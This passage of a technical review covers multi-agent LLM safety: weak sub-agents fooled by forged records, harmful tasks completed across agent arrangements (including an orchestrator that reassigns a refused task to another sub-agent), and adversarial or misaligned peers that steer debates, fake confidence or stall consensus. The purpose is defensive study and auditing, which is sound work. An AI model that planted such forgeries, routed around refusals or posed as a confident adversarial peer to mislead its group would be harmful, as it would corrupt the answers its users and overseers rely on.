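The studies by Wynn and colleagues and by Pappu and colleagues differ too much in models, questions and procedure to show exactly when debate helps. *Compositional RL* (2026) compares 12 collaboration methods and recommends first trying those with several rounds of communication, because they perform well and take little engineering work. A builder can find out whether discussion helps a particular group by saving the agents' answers from before it. If a vote on those answers is as accurate as a vote after the discussion, an ordinary or weighted vote without discussion is enough.

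### Guidance fitted to the weaker model

A strong model can also try to teach a weak one. In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide agent wrote an outline for a mathematics or programming problem, and a solver agent turned the outline into an answer. For vehicle routing, one agent proposed routes and the other checked them. The strong models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the weak ones were versions of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 with about half a billion and one billion parameters, respectively.

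| Solver | Guide | Mathematics | Programming | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 58% | 26% | 69.5% |
| Qwen | GPT-4o | 46% | 20% | 66.8% |
| Qwen | Claude | 48% | 22% | 64.8% |
| Llama | Llama | 46% | 54% | 69.2% |
| Llama | GPT-4o | 48% | 50% | 62.8% |
| Llama | Claude | 38% | 54% | 65.5% |

The solver did worse with a strong guide than with a copy of itself in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and better in only one. The tests used 50 mathematics problems, 50 programming problems and 20 routing problems, so they are weak evidence that strong guides do harm, but better evidence that a much stronger guide did not help. GPT-4o scored 74% on mathematics and programming when it was both guide and solver, so the solver's ability limited the results.

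In the paper, the strong model helps the weak model with complex reasoning by adapting its guidance to the weak model's last reply. A formula estimates how confused the reply is. The estimate rises with scattered vocabulary and words such as "maybe", and falls if the reply is coherent and relevant. The strong model then responds in one of three ways.

- At 2.0 or below, it checks the reply and makes small corrections.
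- Between 2.0 and 3.5, it points out problems and suggests an approach.
- Above 3.5, it breaks the problem into small steps and gives examples.

The weak model tries again until the strong one accepts the answer or the rounds run out. The system also stores successful solutions and shows the weak model the three most similar ones.

The method's threshold changes need correcting before use, because they increase help over time, whereas the paper intends them to reduce it. Both thresholds fall by 0.2 per round, up to a total of 0.6, so a reply with an estimate of 1.8 receives light help in the first round but moderate help in the third, when the lower of the two is 1.6. To reduce help, the thresholds would have to rise.

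The table gives the average results for the four pairs of a strong and a weak model.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 51.0% | 43.5% | 66.6% |
| Adaptive guidance | 64.0% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
| Adaptive guidance with stored solutions | 69.0% | 46.0% | 81.3% |

Much of the improvement may come from checking and trying again. With a perfect checker, one retry and independent attempts, an agent that solves 45% of the mathematics problems would gain 0.45 × 0.55 = 24.8 points and reach 69.8% without any adaptive guidance. GPT-4o and Claude are not perfect checkers, but the pairs used an average of 2.5 to 2.9 rounds of guidance on these problems. Measuring the benefit of adapting the guidance would have required a comparison with fixed guidance, using the same checker and the same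 number of attempts.

When the strong model can solve a problem itself, adaptive guidance saves resources only if guiding and checking the weak model takes less work than answering directly. Guidance is more useful when the weak model has to do the task, for example because only it has access to private data.

### Results with newer models

The models in these four studies are now old, and the conclusions may not all apply to newer ones. GPT-5, the strongest model in the maze study, scored 0.99 with a copy of itself and did almost as well on 10-by-10 mazes. Models this capable may no longer have trouble talking to an equal. GPT-5 still did worse when paired with GPT-5-nano, so a weaker partner can still limit a strong model.

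*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models in 25,960 runs, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 76.6 points, or 82.2 with more reasoning effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 59.9 and ranked above five closed models.

This benchmark pairs every model with the same partners, so it ranks them as teammates but does not repeat the comparisons between strong–weak pairs and pairs of equals. Until someone repeats those with current models, a builder can run a small version that tests each model alone, each with a copy of itself, and the mixed pair with each model speaking first.

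## Safety when a strong model delegates to a weaker one

A strong model that delegates the reading of files to a weaker one usually receives only a summary, whereas in a conversation it can question the weaker model before accepting an answer. If the weaker model mistakes a false record for a true one, the strong model may never see the details that would have exposed the mistake. Ordinary errors pass along a chain of agents in the same way, but an attacker can also plant an error on purpose.

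Coding tools make it easy to have a strong model delegate to a weaker one. In *Subagents*, a May 2026 guide to Codex, OpenAI advises builders to have sub-agents return summaries instead of raw output, and suggests a smaller model for scanning many files. According to Wang and Mannby, the cheaper model often costs a tenth as much per token. They ran an experiment with forged files to measure how this kind of delegation affects safety.

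### How the experiment worked

Each of the 180 test items paired a short passage about invented people and things with a question that had two possible answers. Both answers appeared in the passage, so a model could not succeed by spotting a familiar name. The researchers left the genuine record in the store and added one or more forgeries that supported the wrong answer. Every forgery had a date that did not fit and lacked an archive reference, and a careful reader could notice both flaws.

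They counted harmful revisions, cases where a model answers correctly without the attack but gives the attacker's answer after receiving the forged record. This measure excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

Wang and Mannby compared four arrangements: the strong model reading the files alone, the weak model reading them alone, the strong model delegating to the weak one, and the strong model delegating to a copy of itself. In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the weak one Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of harmful revisions out of 180 for the three tests that covered all four arrangements.

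| Product and forgery | Strong alone | Weak alone | Strong delegating to weak | Strong delegating to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note from an expert | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false note from an expert | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

To force Claude Code to delegate, the researchers removed the strong model's file tools. In Codex, they could only instruct the model to delegate and then check that it had. In ordinary use, an orchestrator can open a file itself when a report looks odd. The delegation figures therefore apply to a system that delegates all its reading, and one that delegates only some of it may do better.

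### Evidence that the weak reader is the cause

Delegation alone does not explain the failures, because sub-agents as strong as the orchestrator hardly ever caused them. Wang and Mannby found the same contrast when they ran the models outside the two products, in a 200-line program they wrote. There, delegation led to harmful revisions in 553 of 900 trials with weaker sub-agents (61%) and in 11 of 540 with equally strong ones (2%).

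They also used the same program to vary the orchestrator. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the system failed on 98 of 180 facts when Opus 4.6 was the orchestrator and on 97 when Sonnet 4.6 was. With Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-20b raised the failures from 98 to 148. In these tests, the choice of reader mattered far more than the choice of orchestrator, as expected under a weakest-link constraint.

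The instructions also differed between the arrangements. A model that read the store alone had to choose between two named answers, whereas an orchestrator wrote its own instructions, usually asking the sub-agent for a summary. The paper describes a control in which the sub-agent receives the original question word for word, but gives no result for it. Sub-agents as capable as their orchestrator also worked from improvised instructions and rarely failed, so the instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though they may harm a weak reader more than a strong one.

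Models adopted the same false text more often when it arrived as a sub-agent's result (102 of 120 trials) than when it arrived as a message from another agent (18 of 39). A strong model apparently treats a sub-agent's report more like data than like someone's opinion.

The effect also appeared in other kinds of files. In small tests on an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive, the strong models never failed when they worked alone, but they failed on 8, 10 and 14 of 20 facts, respectively, when they delegated.

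### Is the group only as safe as its weakest member?

The paper's title, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, describes a strict minimum, under which the system would fail as often as the weak reader does alone. With the expert's note, the system's failure rate was close to the weak reader's in Claude Code and further from it in Codex. With several forgeries together, the system failed 75 times, much nearer to the average of the two models' own figures (68.5) than to the weak reader's 136.

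The system and the weak reader also failed on largely different facts. The next table shows how often the system failed, depending on whether the weak reader had missed the same fact when working alone.

| Product and forgery | Facts the weak reader missed alone | Facts it got right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert's note | 5 of 22 (23%) | 15 of 158 (9%) |
| Codex, expert's note | 20 of 58 (34%) | 24 of 122 (20%) |
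| Claude Code, several forgeries | 57 of 136 (42%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |

In the last row, the weak reader's result did not help predict the system's. Part of the mismatch is chance, because two runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time across the study. Even so, an owner cannot make delegation safe by reserving for the strong model only the questions that the weak reader gets wrong. The weak reader's failures roughly indicate how often the system will fail, but they are a poor guide to which answers will be wrong.

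Delegation added little where the strong model already failed alone. These are the numbers of harmful revisions out of 180 in the remaining tests, for which the researchers did not test the weak reader alone.

| System and forgery | Strong alone | Strong delegating to weak |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, repeated false reports | 0 | 0 |
| Own program, several forgeries | 27 | 149 |
| Claude Code, false correction | 31 | 128 |
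| Codex, several forgeries | 99 | 122 |
| Codex, false correction | 172 | 180 |
| Claude Code, false correction without the two flaws | 175 | 173 |
| Codex, false correction without the two flaws | 180 | 180 |

Delegation is therefore most dangerous when a forgery is good enough to deceive the weak reader but not the strong one. If it deceives both, using the strong reader instead doesn't help. A weaker reader also doesn't always add risk, as the first row shows.

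Wang and Mannby's headline figure is that strong models reading alone failed in only 2 of 1,080 trials, but this total leaves out the forgeries that often deceived them. Adding every forgery that had the two flaws gives 331 failures in 1,980 trials, or 17%. Having a strong model do its own reading therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

According to the paper's subtitle, the failure appears only in multi-agent systems. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey 197 works on the security of such systems and recommend testing claims like this by removing the interaction and seeing whether the failure remains. It does remain when the single agent is Haiku 4.5, which failed more often alone than as part of the system. The subtitle is accurate only for an owner who tested Opus 5 alone and then added the cheaper reader.

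Which member is weakest also depends on the setting. In a simulation with no files to search, Opus 5 adopted the content of a forged document on 91% of items and Haiku 4.5 on 26%, the reverse of their order in the file store. One likely reason is that Opus 5 detects forgeries by comparing records, which it could not do in the simulation.

### What the strong model loses by not reading the files

Claude Code gives access to the sub-agents' reports, so the researchers could see what information Opus 5 received. When Opus 5 opened several forgeries itself, it pointed out their missing origin in all 180 trials. Haiku mentioned the problem in its reports in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 21 of the 96 trials where Haiku mentioned the problem (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where Haiku did not (64%).

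If every report had mentioned the problem and Opus 5 had still accepted 22% of them, the system would have failed about 39 times instead of 75. By this estimate, the missing detail accounts for roughly half of the failures. Opus 5, the strong model, is also partly responsible, because the other failures occurred even though it had received the warning, which it almost never disregarded when it read the files itself.

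This comparison shows only an association, because the researchers did not control what Haiku put in its reports. Among the trials with the expert's note, 55 had reports that mentioned the missing origin. The system failed in 7% of those 55 trials and in 13% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

A separate experiment provides stronger evidence that access to the original source matters, because the researchers controlled that access. Thirteen models first answered a question correctly, then received a message from a supposed expert that argued for the wrong answer and included a citation. Haiku 4.5 accepted the wrong answer on 112 of 180 items when it could no longer see the original source, and on none when it could. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 179 items without the source and on none with it. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to accept wrong answers with the source in view,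 on 90 items.

Wang and Mannby conclude that the best predictor of a wrong answer is whether a model has access to the original evidence when it decides. This holds best when the evidence is genuine and only the message is false. In the file store, Haiku had access to both the genuine record and the forgeries and still chose the wrong answer on 136 facts, so access helps only if the model can tell which evidence to trust.

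The researchers also suggest that delegating makes the strong model check less. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool use when it read the several forgeries itself and 3.2 when it delegated. With the expert's note, the figures were 4.7 and 2.5. If so, the strong model could still detect the forgery, but nothing prompts it to look. This would also explain why the attack failed in a code repository, where one search is enough to check a claim.

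They call this a hypothesis because delegation changed both the amount of checking and the material the strong model saw. In Claude Code, the strong model had also lost its file tools, which directly accounts for some of the drop in tool use. A proper test would keep the delegation the same and either force or forbid one look at the original record. Nobody has yet run that test on this system. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies diffusion of responsibility, a related mechanism in which each member of a team of individually aligned agents leaves a problem for the others.

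### How an error reaches the final answer

Many systems have an aggregator, a model that combines other agents' reports into one answer. Wang and Mannby tested five aggregators from three companies, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, in a simulated chain. An attacker misled a worker model, which then reported its conclusion to the aggregator. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the source.

With honest workers, the aggregators made no mistakes in 780 trials. In the 757 trials where the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error 751 times. This is weak evidence of how good the aggregators' judgement is, since a model that receives one report and nothing to compare it with has no grounds for rejecting it. When the researchers also gave them the source, all five aggregators answered every question correctly, although the workers were still wrong.

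Without the source, a stronger aggregator would have made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash deferred to the expert's message on all but one item when it could not see the source, but was as reliable as the other aggregators when it could, so an even weaker aggregator might have been enough with the source available. However, the source was genuine in this experiment, so the aggregators did not have to choose between real and forged records.

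### Remedies

Wang and Mannby tried three remedies for the file store, with 40 trials each.

| Remedy | Harmful revisions in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| A verifier makes the sub-agent quote the original record | 3 |
| A verifier is told only that the store may be unreliable | 1 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 |

All three helped, but there were too few trials to rank them. Even zero failures in 40 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Plain suspicion did at least as well as quotation, which is surprising if only contact with the evidence matters. A warning may prompt the system to look for flaws it would otherwise overlook.

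Suspicion is easy to add, but an owner who uses it should also test the system on genuine corrections. A system that distrusts every correction would resist forgeries but give outdated answers. Quotation is practical because ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear in the file. This check does not establish that the file is genuine, so the quotation should include the record's date and origin.

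In a simulation with three models, a verifier that quoted the source prevented every harmful revision. A verifier that only stated the correct answer worked equally well for two of the models but less well for GPT-4o-mini. Quoting the source is therefore safer when the model receiving the correction is weak.

If the strong orchestrator reads every record itself, it loses most of the savings from delegation and is still exposed to forgeries it can't detect. A reasonable compromise is to have the cheap model find the relevant files and the orchestrator read the few records that a consequential decision depends on.

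Defences against injected instructions do not solve this problem. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code scans each sub-agent's report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, but does not check whether the content is malicious. Wang and Mannby found that the models resisted explicit instructions in every test, while the successful forgeries looked like ordinary records and contained no requests.

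### When the arrangement is the weak link

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared different arrangements of agents, using GPT-4o in every role to keep ability the same. The systems received harmful tasks, or harmless tasks with a malicious instruction added. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each system fully carried out the harmful request. Magentic-One and the first version of LangGraph have a central orchestrator, while in the other two systems the agents pass work to one another.

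| Type of task | Single agent | Magentic-One | LangGraph, central | LangGraph, decentralised | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code | 62.5 | 83.7 | 52.8 | 24.5 | 73.0 |
| Added instructions | 81.5 | 92.5 | 75.6 | 84.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmful web tasks | 46.0 | 33.6 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 15.9 |
| Harmful use of tools | 57.3 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 27.6 | 65.9 |

Even when every agent used the same model, the share of harmful code tasks completed ranged from 24.5% to 83.7% depending on how the system was organised. Checking only for the least safe model would miss this variation. Adding agents did not always make a system less safe, since LangGraph with a central orchestrator did better than the single agent on all four types of task. But a low completion rate can reflect incompetence as well as refusal. Decentralised LangGraph refused 35% of the harmful code tasks and tried but failed to complete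 another 41%.

Arora and colleagues had a language model read the logs and classify where, if anywhere, each system had refused. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator gives its web agent one small step at a time, such as opening a site or clicking a button, and no agent refused in 66% of the harmful web tasks. In LangGraph with a central orchestrator, the web agent receives a larger part of the task and can recognise its purpose, and no agent refused in 30% of them. The two systems also plan differently, so the size of the steps may not explain the whole gap.

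Some systems had no rule for what should happen after a refusal, so one careful agent could not protect the group by refusing. When Magentic-One's planner declined to make a plan, the system called the next agent anyway. In one LangGraph run, a sub-agent refused a harmful task, and the orchestrator gave the task to another sub-agent, which completed it.

The researchers then repeated two of the tests, replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, in every role. On harmful use of tools, LangGraph's central planner stopped 43% of tasks, down from 79%, but the sub-agents stopped 38%, up from 5%. The share of tasks that met no objection hardly changed, at 15% compared with 16%. On harmful code, that share rose from 81% to 90%. Because the weaker model filled every role, these results do not show how a single weak member affects a strong group.

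In the two studies, information is lost in opposite directions. A sub-agent that receives one small step can't tell what the whole task is for, and an orchestrator that receives a summary can't tell where a claim came from. Yang and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that even when each delegation or summary is valid by itself, the system can lose the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs.

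### Which model the sub-agents use

Wang and Mannby describe cheaper sub-agents as the default in both products, but this is no longer generally true. In October 2025, a product manager for Claude Code, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, announced that Haiku 4.5 ran the built-in sub-agent for exploring code. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) switched that sub-agent to the main conversation's model, with Opus as the upper limit. User-defined sub-agents also run on the main model unless someone chooses another.

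According to OpenAI's Codex guide, a sub-agent inherits the model of the agent that started it unless the user configures a different one. The guide suggests GPT-5.6-terra, the weak reader in the experiment, for scans and large files. The dangerous combination of a strong model and a weaker sub-agent therefore now arises mostly when owners choose it to save money.

Anthropic notes that Claude, as the orchestrator, can pick a model when it starts a sub-agent, and this choice overrides the user's setting for that sub-agent. A weak model can also be passed down to further sub-agents. If Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku, any sub-agents the reviewer starts also run on Haiku by default.

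### How to audit a system that delegates

An audit should test the system in the form in which people will use it. These steps apply the lessons of both studies.

1. List the answers and actions for which a mistake would be costly. For each one, note which agent reads the original material and which agent receives only a report.
2. Check which model each agent actually uses while it is running. In Claude Code, the /tasks command shows this. The settings alone are not enough, because Claude Code can move a sub-agent to a fallback model after an error. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a user describes an orchestrator that replied that it could not select the requested model for its sub-agents.
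3. Copy part of the real store and add false records of several kinds, leaving the genuine ones in place. Codex failed 44 times with the expert's note and never with repeated false reports, so a test with one kind of forgery can miss the weakness. Add some genuine corrections too, to find out whether the system rejects them.
4. Ask the same questions in all four arrangements, and repeat the delegation on a clean copy of the store. At about 28 cents per trial, the figure in the study, 180 questions in four arrangements would come to about $200. No failures in 180 trials would mean that the true rate is probably below 2%.
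5. Compare the results. If the strong model also fails alone, the store needs better protection, such as a check on where files come from. If the system fails only with the weaker sub-agent, the reader is the problem. If it fails with an equal one too, look at the instructions and at what the reports leave out.
6. Read a sample of the reports and count how many include the dates, sources and contradictions that the decision depends on. Codex lets users open a sub-agent's thread, which helps to show what it read.
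7. Give the system some openly harmful tasks as well. Check that a refusal by any agent stops the task, and that each sub-agent knows enough about the purpose of its work to refuse.
8. Add one remedy at a time and run the failed questions again, together with new ones. Repeat the audit whenever the product or one of its models changes, since an update can replace the reader without any change to the owner's settings.

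## Limiting the influence of a misaligned member

A misaligned member works from inside the group, unlike an outside attacker who plants forged files. The other members may not know which member is misaligned, so they may be unable to exclude it, but they can follow rules that limit how much any one member can change the group's result.

### How many misaligned members a group can tolerate

A member is Byzantine if it may send any message, including different messages to different members. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In their example, generals around an enemy city have to agree by messenger whether to attack, and some of the generals may be traitors.

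Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell from these messages whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

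Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order on to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so a group of seven can tolerate two. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could each play the parts of up to f members and solve the case of three generals with one traitor, which has no solution. The protection also requires many messages, because the lieutenants have to relay what others relayed to them. With seven members and two traitors, passing on a single order takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages.

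The limit disappears if members sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature. The second lieutenant could not then invent an order to retreat, and the lieutenants would catch a commander who signed two different orders as soon as they compared them. A team of language models can get similar protection from software that posts every message to a log that all members read.

These methods make honest members act on the same information, but a signed message can still be false. Lamport and colleagues have the generals vote on the plan. They argue that a few traitors can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That argument does not apply to a question with one right answer, because a single misaligned vote can make the wrong answer win if half the honest members are mistaken.

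### Trimming extreme values

Groups of robots or vehicles often have to agree on a number, such as a speed or a direction. In a common method, each member repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. But a member that never changes its value, whether on purpose or because of a fault, can then pull all the others to that value.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed a rule called W-MSR that prevents this. Each honest member assumes at most F of its neighbours are misaligned and repeats three steps.

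1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It deletes the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose an agent holds the value 11 and receives 10, 12, 11 and 50. The plain average of all five values is 18.8. With F = 1, the agent deletes 50 and 10, and the average of the remaining 11, 11 and 12 is 11.3.

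The rule works without identifying the misaligned member. If a misaligned neighbour's high value remains after trimming, the agent has deleted F other values at least as high. At most F neighbours are misaligned, and the remaining value belongs to one of them, so at least one deleted value came from an honest neighbour. The remaining value is therefore no higher than that honest neighbour's value. The same argument applies to low values, so honest members' values always stay within the range of their starting values.

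A misaligned member can still steer the group within the range of the other members' starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members in which one tried to prevent agreement and drive the others outside that range. It succeeded under plain averaging and failed under W-MSR. They note, however, that it could still have led the others to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it.

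### Which networks allow trimming

Trimming can prevent agreement even when every member is honest. In one example, eight members are split into two groups of four, and the two groups start with different values. Every member hears from the other three in its own group and from two in the other group. With F = 2, each member deletes both values from the other group, so no member ever changes its value.

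LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping subsets of members, at least one subset contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that subset. If up to F neighbours of each honest member may be misaligned, a (2F + 1)-robust network guarantees agreement, but one that is not (F + 1)-robust cannot. The *Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes this demanding condition as the trade-off for using a rule that needs little computation and only local information.

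If every member hears every other, the conditions in the 2013 paper reduce to counts of members. To tolerate F misaligned members, the group needs more than 3F members in total if a misaligned member can send different values to different neighbours, which is the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem. It needs only more than 2F if a misaligned member has to send everyone the same value. A shared log imposes that restriction, so it reduces the number of honest members required.

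A designer can build a large network to be robust, although no efficient method exists for checking whether a given large network is robust. To tolerate one misaligned neighbour, the designer can start with five members that all hear one another, then add members that each hear at least three existing ones.

### Honest experts lose influence too

W-MSR deletes values because they are extreme, whether or not they are true. In the example above, the 10 it deleted was reported as honestly as the 12 it kept. If the 50 had been correct and had come from the only agent with a working sensor, the plain average would have been off by 31.2 and the trimmed average by 38.7. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that no resilient rule can guarantee that members agree on the true average.

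Choosing F involves the same compromise. If F is too low, values from misaligned members get through, and if it is too high, members ignore more honest values. Similarly, discussion teams that averaged opinions resisted a saboteur but also diluted their expert's knowledge. Trimming therefore suits measurements that all members can make about equally well, but not questions that only one member can answer.

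### Tests among language-model agents

Written answers have no natural order from lowest to highest, so designers need another way to decide which ones to discount. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) gives more weight to answers from agents that report more confidence. In its tests on school mathematics, groups of seven kept reaching agreement with up to six malicious members in most network layouts. This is consistent with the limit of 3f + 1 because a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, whereas a language model can work out a mathematics answer for itself.

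But a misaligned member can lie about its confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the method against adversaries that sent a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. They compared it with their own rule, in which each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. Of the answers it scores below its own, the agent discards the lowest, up to F of them, then revises its answer using the rest.

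The table shows how the accuracy of the four strong agents changed over six rounds, in groups of seven where every agent heard all the others. The other three agents were two weak agents and one adversary in the first three tests, and three adversaries in the last.

| Strong model and test | Trusting reported confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
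| GPT-5, common sense | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

Scoring by the receiver is clearly safer than trusting reported confidence, but the strong agents still did slightly worse than before they communicated. In the GPT-5.6-sol test, all four strong agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a vote on the first answers would have been right every time, despite three adversaries. After six rounds of communication, the majority was right 93% of the time. The six rounds also took 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for a vote.

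Receiver scoring depends on each agent's judgement. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own mistake. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) instead uses separate evaluators to score the workers' answers, and combines the scores in a way that limits the effect of dishonest evaluators. The design has no leader, because a series of malicious leaders could keep forcing the group to start again.

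Misaligned members can also cause harm by delaying a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small Qwen3 models to settle on one of their starting numbers, though the models had no reason to prefer one number over another. Even with no misaligned members, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. Merely mentioning that malicious agents might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

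When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely agreed on an invalid number. The stopping rule contributed, because it required two thirds of all agents to vote to stop. With one malicious agent, this meant six of the eight honest agents, but with four, it meant all eight. A designer can avoid such delays by having ordinary software trim the numbers or count the votes at a fixed time.

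### Why a capable misaligned member is more dangerous

Rules that treat all members alike ignore how persuasive each one is. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, measured this in panels of three models that answered mathematics questions, read one another's full answers and revised their own. For each pair of models, they compared four panels:

- three copies of the first model, called the receiver
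- three copies of the second model, called the peer
- two receivers and one honest peer
- two receivers and the same peer with instructions to defend a plausible wrong answer.

The first panel shows how much receivers change their answers without a different model present, so the researchers subtracted its change in accuracy from that of the mixed panels. The second shows how good the peer is. The peer's advantage is its accuracy minus the receiver's before any discussion. The acceptance rate is how often a receiver with a wrong answer became right after reading a correct one from the peer. The receivers' gain from an honest peer was close to

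gain ≈ 1.09 × advantage × acceptance rate,

with an advantage below zero counted as zero. For example, GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage of 36.0 points over Llama-70B, which accepted 71% of its corrections. The formula gives a gain of 27.8 points, and the measured gain was 28.2.

This close fit is partly due to arithmetic. If the peer correctly answers nearly every question that the receivers do, its advantage is roughly the share of questions that only it answers correctly, and the receivers gain whatever part of that share they accept. Two further pairs with Qwen-7B as the receiver provided a better test. Qwen-7B's acceptance rate was about the same for both peers, at 62% and 60%, but the peers' advantages were 9.1 and 21.5 points. The formula fitted to the earlier pairs predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points, and the measured gains were 7.9 and 16.9.

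The table shows the nine original pairs after one exchange of answers. The last two columns give the share of the receivers' correct answers that became wrong.

| Receiver and peer | Peer's advantage (points) | Acceptance rate | Gain from honest peer (points) | Correct answers lost, three receivers | Correct answers lost, adversarial peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-7B | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
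| Qwen-7B, Llama-8B | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini-Flash, GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini-Flash | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama-8B, Qwen-7B | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama-1B, Gemma-2B | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 | 18.4% | 29.4% |
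| Llama-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 | 8.8% | 30.9% |

Weaker peers, whether honest or adversarial, made little difference, leaving the receivers about half a point above the uniform panel on average. Stronger peers raised accuracy by 9.6 points when honest, but left it 4.8 points below the uniform panel when adversarial. The least aligned member is therefore most dangerous when it is also capable, because the others have good reason to listen to it.

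The evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. With only six stronger peers, chance could explain the average loss of 4.8 points. All the large losses of correct answers occurred in Llama receivers, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B lost very few more than usual. The damage a misaligned member does depends on the model receiving its messages as well as on its own ability.

More rounds can increase the damage. By the fourth revision, Qwen-7B receivers scored 21.4 points above the uniform panel with an honest GPT-OSS-120B, but 6.2 points below it with an adversarial one. On questions that required combining several facts, an adversarial Qwen-7B did little harm to stronger Gemma-3-12B receivers at first, but lowered their accuracy by 4.5 points by the fourth revision. An adversarial copy of Gemma lowered it by 9.5 points, so a misaligned member doesn't need to be stronger than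 the others to do harm.

### Adding a peer that might be misaligned

An owner who adds a strong model to a panel has to weigh its likely benefit against the chance that it is misaligned. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) expresses this trade-off as a break-even probability, which is the benefit of an honest peer divided by the sum of that benefit and the harm from an adversarial one.

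The study measures both the benefit of an honest peer and the harm of an adversarial one by the harmful-revision rate, the share of changed answers that end up wrong. For Llama-70B on hard mathematics problems, the rate was 89% in a uniform panel, 35% with an honest GPT-OSS-120B peer and 90% with an adversarial one. An honest peer therefore lowers the rate by 54 points, while an adversarial one raises it by only 1. By this measure, an owner should add the peer unless the probability that it is adversarial exceeds the break-even point of 98%.

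This measure misses most of the harm because it leaves out how often the models change their answers. They changed them in 12% of cases in the uniform panel and 44% with the adversarial peer, so the share of all answers that changed to a wrong one rose from 11% to about 40%.

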